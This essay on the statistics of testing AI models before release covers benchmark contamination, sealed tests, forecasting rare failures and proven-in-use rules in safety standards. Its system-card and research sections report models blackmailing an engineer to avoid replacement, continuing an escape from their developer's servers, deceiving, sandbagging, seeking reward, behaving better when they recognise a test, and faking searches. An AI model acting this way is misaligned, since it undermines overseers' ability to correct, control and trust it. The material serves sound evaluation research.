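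LMArena planned to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. The new votes are a fresh test only if the site scores them separately from the old ones. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, for example, would leave about three fifths of the bias. Singh and colleagues would instead require the site to publish every variant's score permanently.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that training on Arena conversations more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is not contamination, because the model didn't train on the test questions. The gain is real if deployed users send similar requests, but otherwise the test has the wrong operational profile.

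### Test cases in the training data

Language models train on so much text that developers may not know which tests it contains. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways tests get in, including copies of benchmark files on the web, solution write-ups and deliberate inclusion. A filter for exact matches will miss a paraphrase. In experiments with small models on one set of mathematics problems, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that even a single copy of the test set in the training data lowered the error below the estimated minimum for any amount of training on data without the test.

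SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can undermine a widely used test. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a reported problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many of the hidden tests were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole set, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tests would struggle to score much above 84%, and the leading score was already 80.9%.

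Second, models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some of them. The audit doesn't estimate how much this raised scores. Because unfair tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

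OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The leading pass rate on the set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that passes 80% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes may reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

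*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured contamination more directly. The researchers gave four publicly available models a test question with some solved examples, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

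Marking leaked questions wrong is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of them without relying on the leak. On HumanEval it cuts ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%, and neither figure is a credible measure of its programming ability. Excluding the leaked questions removes nearly all of the test and leaves six problems. ERNIE solved all six, which gives a 95% upper bound of 39% on its failure rate. A low leak count doesn't prove that a test is clean, because a model may benefit from text that it can't reproduce word for word.

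### Retesting the cases that failed

Developers naturally want to rerun the cases that failed. Suppose version B failed on 6 of a fixed set of 600 requests. The team adds those six requests, with the correct answers, to the training data, and version C then passes all 600. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.5% on C's failure rate. But if C has learned only those six answers, it will still fail on about 1% of new requests. C would also pass the retest if it had improved more generally, so the result can't distinguish between the two. Relying on it effectively removes the six failures from the count on the assumption that they have been fixed.

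To find out whether the repair works beyond the old failures, the team needs new requests of the same kind, with different goods, amounts and wording. Some should look like the old failures but call for the opposite decision. Otherwise a model that has learned to refuse every refund for a damaged parcel could pass.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that small changes to familiar tasks can lower scores. It describes a rerun of an existing comparison between 89 programming tasks and altered versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, so its failure rate almost doubled. Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder. But in another study described in the paper, Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden grading rule even after testers had edited the task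 to contradict it, which is hard to explain except by memory.

Tests that exposed earlier failures are still useful, because if C fails one of them again, the repair didn't work. But estimating how often C fails overall requires a fresh sample from the operational profile.

### Sealed tests, counted attempts and a fixed stopping rule

A sealed test is one that the developers can't see until they have frozen the release candidate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately, password-protecting any that are published, and filtering training data for canary strings, which are unusual markers that identify test files.

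Someone outside the development team should hold the sealed test, but running it can still reveal the prompts to the developer. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that serve models through their own interfaces receive every prompt Arena users send to those models. The holder therefore needs the developer's assurance that it won't keep the test prompts or train on them. Sealing the test also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently.

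If the candidate fails and the developers study the failures, those cases become development data, and the next candidate needs new test cases. The record should count every attempt, including abandoned tests and discarded snapshots, so that the assessor can correct for repeated attempts. To keep the total chance of passing a bad candidate below 5% over ten attempts, the assessor can allow each attempt a 0.5% chance. Each attempt then needs 528 runs without a failure, instead of 299, to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

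The same 528 sealed cases can be used for all ten attempts, as long as the holder tells the developers only whether each candidate passed and testing ends at the first pass. The developers then hear only "failed" before they build each new candidate, so they learn nothing about particular cases. If the holder reported the number of failures each time, ten attempts could produce more than 10²² different histories, and the simple correction would no longer hold.

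The assessor must also fix the stopping rule in advance. An agent that fails in 1% of runs will eventually complete 300 in a row without a failure, after about 1,900 runs on average. If a team reported only that streak, the agent would look more reliable than it is.

Milder flexibility also raises the chance of wrongly passing a system. Requiring 299 runs with no failures limits the chance of passing a system with a 1% failure rate to 5%, and so does requiring 473 runs with at most one failure. A tester who plans the first test and switches to the second after seeing one failure has a 7.6% chance of passing such a system. The tester can keep the option of extending the test by planning for it at the start and requiring more runs. For example, the plan could pass the system after 350 runs with no failures, or continue to 520 runs if exactly one of the first 350 fails and pass the system only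 if there are no further failures. This keeps the chance at 4.9%.

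## What do runs before release say about a deployed language model or agent?

Sealed tests and a full count of attempts give a fair score for one configuration on one set of tasks. But the released configuration is often different, and people use it for their own tasks. Much of what outsiders know about these differences comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model.

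### Which version did the testers run?

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 throughout its later training, and the model's 2025 system card reports results from the final model and from earlier snapshots. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, to test an early snapshot. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and advised against deploying that snapshot publicly or within Anthropic.

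Anthropic released Opus 4 after further training because, it said, the final model behaved differently. It attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to the fact that early snapshots obeyed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) even when these were harmful. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data set containing harmful system prompts, so it restored the data and made several other changes to the training. Early snapshots had almost always agreed to help a fake medical-advice app sell sham products, while the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

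Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It judged the difference mainly from its own automated audit, in which an AI agent plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

| | Apollo's tests | Anthropic's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | Very high rates of deception | Similar problems |
| Final model | No results | Roughly in line with other released models |

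Estimating the missing cell from the other three assumes that the extra training improved behaviour about equally in both sets of tests. This is plausible because both sets had found similar problems in the early snapshot. But Anthropic had been testing and adjusting the model all along, so it may have improved more on Anthropic's tests than on tests that weren't used to guide those adjustments.

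Rerunning Apollo's scenarios on the final model could have settled much of this with fairly little effort. If the early snapshot had schemed in 30% of runs in one scenario, 100 runs of the final model without scheming would have put the upper bound on its rate at 3%. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called not hiring Apollo again a strange choice, but praised the card overall and criticised other companies for admitting less.

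*Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to testing such an early snapshot at all. When an audit turns up many obvious faults, nobody has time to look for subtle ones, and testers may blame an obvious fault for failures with another cause. Fixing the snapshot's obedience to system prompts would then leave those failures in place.

Other cards pool results from several versions of a model or apply one version's results to another. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes that model's card on a search for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The search covered 1,000 transcripts from at least four versions, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final snapshot and none of those showed sandbagging, the upper bound on that snapshot's sandbagging rate would be 1.2%, rather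 than the 0.3% for 1,000 such transcripts.

In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5 is for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports how well Mythos 5 resists attacks on agents and applies the result to Fable 5 "by extension". This is reasonable to the extent that the shared weights determine the result, but it would not be reasonable to apply Mythos 5's rate of wrongful refusals to Fable 5, because the extra safeguards could make them more common.

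### What changes between a test and use

Testers often switch safeguards off to see how a model behaves without them. On tests of malicious coding requests, Opus 4 scored 88% for safety without safeguards and close to 100% with them. The 12% failure rate measures how much safety on these tests depends on the safeguards, and users would see it only if those safeguards stopped working.

Testing a model without its training to refuse harmful requests is even less like deployed use. Anthropic tested such a version of Claude Opus 5 and found that it fell well short of the capability needed to run an influence campaign autonomously. The fully trained model refused to take part. Because the first result is about capability and the second is about willingness, runs of one version can't replace runs of the other.

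The same model can also behave differently in different products. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

Some of the most alarming results come from agents running with reduced safeguards. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 cyber evaluations in which agents escaped containment or affected real systems. They use such incidents to classify causes of failure but calculate no rates from them, because the published accounts don't include the exposure.

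Artificial tasks make a rate harder to interpret even when the exposure is known. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that a new system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as having the same values as Opus 4, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to use blackmail or accept its replacement.

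The 84% failure rate comes from repeated runs of one invented scenario. If 1 in 10 million real conversations resembled it, they would produce about 1 failure per 12 million conversations, but nobody knows the true share.

Comparisons between models depend less on this missing number. Opus 4 blackmailed more often than earlier models did in the same scenario. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Apollo's tests, in most of which the model was told to pursue a goal "at any cost". It was unsure of the absolute level of risk because of the tests' artificial features, but found the sharp increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

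### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models mention in their written reasoning that they are being evaluated. In an experimental training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training, this happened in 2.0% of samples at an early checkpoint and 20.6% at a late one. OpenAI later found that o3 and newer models also reasoned more about aspects of their situation, such as being evaluated, as training progressed.

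Apollo and OpenAI found in experiments with o3 that reasoning about being evaluated causes the model to take fewer covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. However, models sometimes misbehaved even after correctly guessing the purpose of a test.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model acts covertly in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If the share of test runs in which it suspects a test rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of covert action falls from 9.8% to 8.4%, while the rate in deployment runs where it has no such suspicion stays at 10%. A growth model fitted to the test results would show an improvement that users would not experience.

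In the joint study, training against covert behaviour cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Even if every run in that 4.5% would otherwise have been covert, stated suspicion would explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the rate fell. The model may have improved, or it may have recognised many more tests than it mentioned.

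Later work at OpenAI suggests that a model could recognise a test without saying so. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed complete records of GPT-5.2's runs to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. Yet while doing the tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in only 27% of runs on scheming tests and 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating. This doesn't prove that the model silently recognised the other tests, because the copy was asked directly and often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style wording, which the model may ignore when nobody asks.

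### What one failure proves

Suppose an agent completes 999 of 1,000 test runs and deletes a customer's records without permission in the other. That failure proves, without any assumption about what users will do, that this configuration can delete records without permission. The runs also give an upper bound of about 0.47% on the failure rate, but that bound holds in deployment only under the conditions for pooling.

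This asymmetry is a good reason to take failures in testing seriously, but one failure is weak evidence of how often a system fails. Even a system that fails once in 20,000 runs has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. Knowing that a failure is possible matters more when the failure would do more harm. A shop expects its refund agent to make an occasional mistake, but a single successful theft of a model's weights could be a disaster.

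The proof also applies only to the configuration that failed, and later training may remove the failure. The snapshots of Opus 4 had several faults, which fared differently:

- Obedience to harmful system prompts became rare after Anthropic changed the training.
- An early snapshot sometimes adopted the role of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, because about 150,000 transcripts from that research had entered its training data. Targeted training largely, but not completely, removed this behaviour.
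- When a scenario led the model to believe that it had already begun a viable escape from Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Ordinary training hardly discouraged this, Anthropic added countermeasures only very late, and the behaviour largely remained in the final model.

A failure in an early snapshot is a reason to test the final model for the same fault, even if the developer has since changed the weights. The early failure alone doesn't show that the final model has the fault.

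Later training can also partly undo a repair. In the joint study, training against covert behaviour reduced o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 8.7% to 0.3%. Further training in skills such as coding raised it to 0.8%. The later rate was still far below the original, but tests run straight after the repair would have understated it by more than half.

Some faults grow as training continues, so an early snapshot that doesn't show them isn't reassuring either. In another experiment, OpenAI took snapshots from a training run of o3 and gave two copies of each some invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and a rival authority preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. OpenAI measured reward seeking by how much the copies' output differed in the direction the grader preferred, and this difference grew over the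 training run.

Later training may also hide a fault instead of removing it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should test intermediate snapshots, because a model might show a tendency to scheme for a while and then learn to conceal it. Apollo also wants outsiders to inspect training data and review how developers responded to warning signs. A developer that retrains whenever it sees worrying reasoning may select a model whose reasoning only looks harmless.

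Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. It also says that a rise and fall in ordinary misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or ignoring instructions, is weaker evidence of concealment. By that standard, Opus 4's obedience to harmful prompts seems more likely to have been fixed than hidden.

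Passing a final test is reassuring only if the test would have detected a fault. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, criticises the assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because when Anthropic tried its auditors' methods on models with deliberately planted faults, the auditors failed to catch one of similar ability. Redwood adds that if Mythos Preview were misaligned, tests of its alignment would probably be less reliable, since the model might be working against them.

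### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Deployment involves far more runs than any test. A thousand queries without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows 300 failures in 100,000 queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each query. A query that produced a safe answer once may occasionally produce an unsafe one, so they measure how often it does and call this the query's elicitation probability.

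Many small probabilities can add up, but often a few unusually risky queries carry most of the danger, so the method forecasts how risky the worst ones will be. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%.

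Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with results from up to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other equally harmful answers.

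| Quantity forecast | Typical error of the method | Typical error of a log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

These factors come from the average errors on a logarithmic scale. A few very bad forecasts raise the average, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of 10. Many of the large errors also involve tiny probabilities. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model, so its errors tend to be on the cautious side.

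The method extrapolates from fewer queries to more on the same model, so it needs no assumption about how further training will change the model. It does assume that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues did not test. Users may find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The experiments also covered increases of at most a thousandfold, whereas deployed models handle billions of queries a day, so a forecast at that scale would extend the fitted line well past the range anyone has checked.

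### Replaying real conversations

Old conversations can supply realistic demands for testing a new model. Williams and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the release candidate write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for deployment. This method reuses the demands users made on the old version but discards the outcomes, so every counted reply comes from the new model.

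OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested its method on four GPT-5-series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the rates measured after release, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model came out. The other forecasts were retrospective. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

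The replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer that had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model based on that prediction.

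The study also tested a very simple use of old runs: assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the one it replaces. For GPT-5.4, this guess was within a factor of 1.5 in 9 of the 20 categories. The replay was closer in 11, but its average score was no better.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and that such changes matter most for a release decision. But selecting those categories favours the replay, because the simple guess must be wrong by at least that factor in all of them. In the other nine, the simple guess must be nearly right, and the replay did better in only three. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. The published comparisons don't show how often a large change happens when the replay predicts one, which would be more useful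 to know.

The replay predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods made a prediction, while the difficult prompts were right in 7. The replay also gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested. The copy of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real use.

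To trace the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the demands the same as in deployment, so any large discrepancy had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, which suggests that the mix of demands changed only modestly between these neighbouring releases. The mix may change much more when a model gains a major new ability.

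Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. Giving that model the original conversation, the matching code and other aids made the imitation so realistic that a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them.

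The sample of conversations left out business customers, temporary chats and any chat with an attached file. The same automatic graders produced the forecasts and the later measurements, so if they missed half of all lies in both, the forecast would look accurate even though both rates were too low. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

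Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Estimates from the public conversations were also right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Staged rollout

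In a staged rollout, the developer releases the frozen configuration to a small share of users, watches for failures, and expands access only if there are few enough. The demands come from real use, and the developer can limit how many people a bad version reaches.

After a stage with no failures, the number that could still occur in the next stage depends on how much larger that stage is. By the rule of three, the next stage could have up to about 30 failures if it is ten times as long, and about 6 if it is twice as long, whether the first stage had a thousand runs or a million. These limits assume that the developer notices every failure. If users report only 30% of failures, a stage with no reports raises the limits to about 100 and 20. That many failures may be acceptable if they are mistaken refunds, but not if each could kill someone.

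The first users may also differ from later ones, and attackers in particular may wait until the system is widely available. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small trial can help when test queries differ from real ones but can't account for changes over time.

Such changes can be large. In OpenAI's data, the median variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. A developer that compares a new model's first week with the old model's last month could therefore mistake a change in use for a change in reliability. The developer can avoid this by randomly assigning users to the two models over the same weeks.

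Monitoring during the rollout can give a warning before any failure occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries and using its growth to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

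## What do standards and regulators accept from earlier versions?

A developer whose rollout has gone well may want to reuse its record to support the next version or another product. Engineering standards and regulators have handled such requests for decades, mostly for conventional software. Their rules serve different purposes, but they can be compared by when they allow evidence from before a change, or from before approval, to support a claim about the current system.

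### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as software that shuts down a reactor when it overheats. It grades their safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. A supplier normally earns a level by following prescribed development methods. A supplier that didn't follow them can instead argue that the product is "proven in use", meaning that its operating record is good enough.

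In an annex on existing software, IEC (2000) gives the failure-free record that each level requires for 95% confidence:

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
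| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of each range. For 99% confidence, the supplier needs about 50% more operation. One machine would take about 340,000 years to reach SIL 4 in continuous use, so suppliers have to add up the hours of many machines. The annex allows this if all the machines ran exactly the software version the new system will use, the operational profile is similar, and the operators had an effective system for reporting failures. The runs must also be independent and free of failures.

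An earlier version's runs therefore don't count. If refunds were a safety function, version C's 300 failure-free requests would just reach the SIL 1 figure, and the runs of versions A and B couldn't be added to them. Version B couldn't qualify for any level even on its own runs, because the annex's formula covers only runs without failures. That is stricter than is statistically necessary, since B's upper bound of 2.0% lies within the range for SIL 1.

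Even when all the runs are of the identical version, an assessor may count only some of them. In one of the annex's examples, a program has run at least 7.5 million times at several sites. The assessor estimates that one run in 100 meets the conditions, and so counts 75,000. The annex then assumes that the program has 4,000 properties to test, each equally likely to come up. On that assumption, it calculates a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that the runs missed any of them. Real demands are rarely spread so evenly. If one kind of demand came up once in 100,000 runs, there would be a 47% chance that 75,000 runs never included it.

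The IEC also tells developers to work out which modules a software change will affect before they make it, then reverify the changed module, all the affected modules, or the complete system. This can save a lot of testing, but it doesn't carry the old version's operating record over to the new one.

IEC guidance, which the manufacturer Omron (2025) reproduces, requires more evidence if the new conditions of use differ in any way from the earlier ones. The supplier must then show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the safety level it wants. A proven-in-use claim covers only the functions and interfaces that meet these requirements, so a good record for one function doesn't support a claim for the rest of the product.

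The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum paperwork, including failure records that separate safe failures from dangerous ones, recorded hours of use, a history of firmware revisions, and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". Few developers of language-model agents could produce all of this for last year's versions.

The IEC is inconsistent about the strictest levels. The annex's table goes up to SIL 4, but a later specification, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), provides for proven-in-use claims about existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. It warns that hidden internal states can change how software behaves even when the recorded conditions are identical.

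The related European railway standard EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems, and *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) cites it alongside IEC 61508. (EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists the 2018 edition as withdrawn from 2 June 2026.) BSI's published scope for the general railway standard, EN 50126-1, includes changes to accepted systems, but only "insofar as existing systems are being modified". An operator that replaces one controller doesn't have to put the rest of the line through the standard again. This rule works well when engineers can tell which parts a change doesn't affect.

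### When suppliers "put in the numbers"

Assessors have told the safety researcher Peter Ladkin that many developers add up their operating hours and read off a safety integrity level (SIL). Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a supplier who wants SIL 3 for an operating system because its logs show about 100 million hours without a failure. They call this far more than SIL 3 requires, but it is only a third of the hours required by the IEC annex's table. The requirements differ because Ladkin and Littlewood use the highest failure rate each level allows, which takes a tenth of the hours to support.

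Their more serious objection is that the hours may not be separate runs. An operating system carries information from one moment to the next, so they treat everything it receives between start-up and shutdown as a single input. A sequence that long will almost never occur twice, and nobody can show that the next customer's sequences will follow the same distribution. An agent that remembers earlier tasks has the same problem, because a thousand tasks in one continuous session may count as one run. The statistics suit software that returns to a known starting state after each demand, as the refund agent would if it began every request with an empty memory.

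The annex specifies a "similar" operational profile in one place and an equal distribution of inputs in another. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile must be identical. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a rare combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the old records, but the new application occasionally produces it, and the software then stops performing its function.

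A "similar" profile may be enough to support a modest reliability claim but not a strong one. If one demand in 1,000 triggers the maintenance mode, that mode adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability. This is negligible for a function that may fail in 5% of demands, but it equals the entire failure probability allowed at SIL 3.

Some differences stay hidden until somebody looks for them. In another of their cases, a developer assured the assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

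Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes two versions of an invented temperature sensor. About 100 sensors have run version 1.4 for half a million hours without a failure. The supplier then installs the same software with new chips in a plant with harsher conditions. The chips raise several error signals at once, the error log overflows, and the sensor fails about every two weeks. That is about 300 times the rate allowed at SIL 1, which is one failure in 100,000 hours.

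The supplier fixes the fault and releases version 1.5, which has no operating record. The new version needs 300,000 failure-free hours of its own to support SIL 1 and 3 million to support SIL 2. (Ladkin calls this 90% confidence, but the formula gives 95%.) A customer who requires SIL 2 buys from a competitor instead. The competitor keeps poorer logs and never changes its software, but it followed the prescribed development steps. Resetting the record after each repair is statistically sound, but here it penalises the supplier that looked hardest for failures and fixed them. In a mailing-list message, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), Ladkin reported that many of the experts who maintain IEC 61508 found its criteria unsatisfactory in some way.

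Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject most such statistics. They give the example of a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows. It succeeds 65,535 times, which would give an upper bound on its failure rate of about 1 in 22,000 runs, but it is certain to fail on the next run. They also point out that a million copies running for an hour each don't show that any copy can run for two hours.

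Both examples violate the assumption that the failure probability stays constant, which Ladkin and Littlewood also require suppliers to prove. They disagree with Daniels and Tudor mainly about how often anyone can prove it. Daniels and Tudor think it can be proved for a simple interlock with no memory, but not for most software.

Civil aviation practice is consistent with their view. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, doesn't let developers derive a failure rate from how much care they took, and says that the available methods of predicting software reliability didn't justify confidence. Approval depends on meeting development objectives. In defence of this approach, Daniels and Tudor cite nearly 30 years in which no passenger aircraft was lost because software developed this way failed to implement its requirements.

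That record covers many different programs, so it is evidence about a development process rather than any one version. The record also depends on how failure is defined. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a sensor failed and the flight-control software then did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Under those requirements, the software's behavior on both flights would have counted as a success.

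### At least as good as the last one

Some regulators ask how a new product compares with an old one rather than for a failure rate. In the United States, most makers of moderate-risk medical devices use the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or make the device less safe or effective. French railway law similarly requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the earlier system.

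Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody seemed to have defined such claims formally or studied what they imply for assessment. Neither rule gives a value for *c*, the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one, or requires anyone to know the old system's failure rate. If the old device fails in 5% of uses, an equivalent one may also fail in 5%.

Reliability can also worsen unnoticed when each device is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose each new device fails 10% more often than the last, a difference too small for the tests to detect. After ten generations, a failure rate of 1% has become 2.6%. Testers would need roughly 130,000 runs of each device to have an 80% chance of detecting a single step from 1% to 1.1%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

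The word "globally" raises a different problem because it suggests that a system may get worse in one respect if it improves enough in others. Suppose the old signalling would lead to four derailments and one collision in a century, and the new signalling to two of each. Total accidents would fall from five to four, but collisions would double. Whether the new system is at least as safe depends on how many people each kind of accident hurts.

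### Approving retraining in advance

The comparison is harder for a learned medical device because its manufacturer may want to retrain it several times a year. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that training and test data should be independent, and it lists patients, sites and methods of data collection as possible sources of dependence. The principles aren't binding, but this one addresses an easy mistake. Suppose 60 of 300 test scans come from patients whose other scans were in the training data, and the device gets all 60 right. If it fails on 5% of scans from new patients, the test will show a failure rate of only 4%.

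In 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to approve some changes in advance. The agency published its final guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how updates reach users. Once the agency has authorised the device with its plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for changes that follow the plan.

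A hypothetical plan shows how this works for software that flags bleeding on head scans. The maker plans to retrain it on scans from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, without changing its purpose or the type of scan it reads. The protocol sets aside 400 scans with bleeding and 1,000 without, all from patients who aren't in the training data. A retrained model may replace the old one only if two things are true:

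- The 95% lower bound on the share of bleeds it detects is at least 90%.
- It raises fewer false alarms than the authorised version on the same 1,000 scans.

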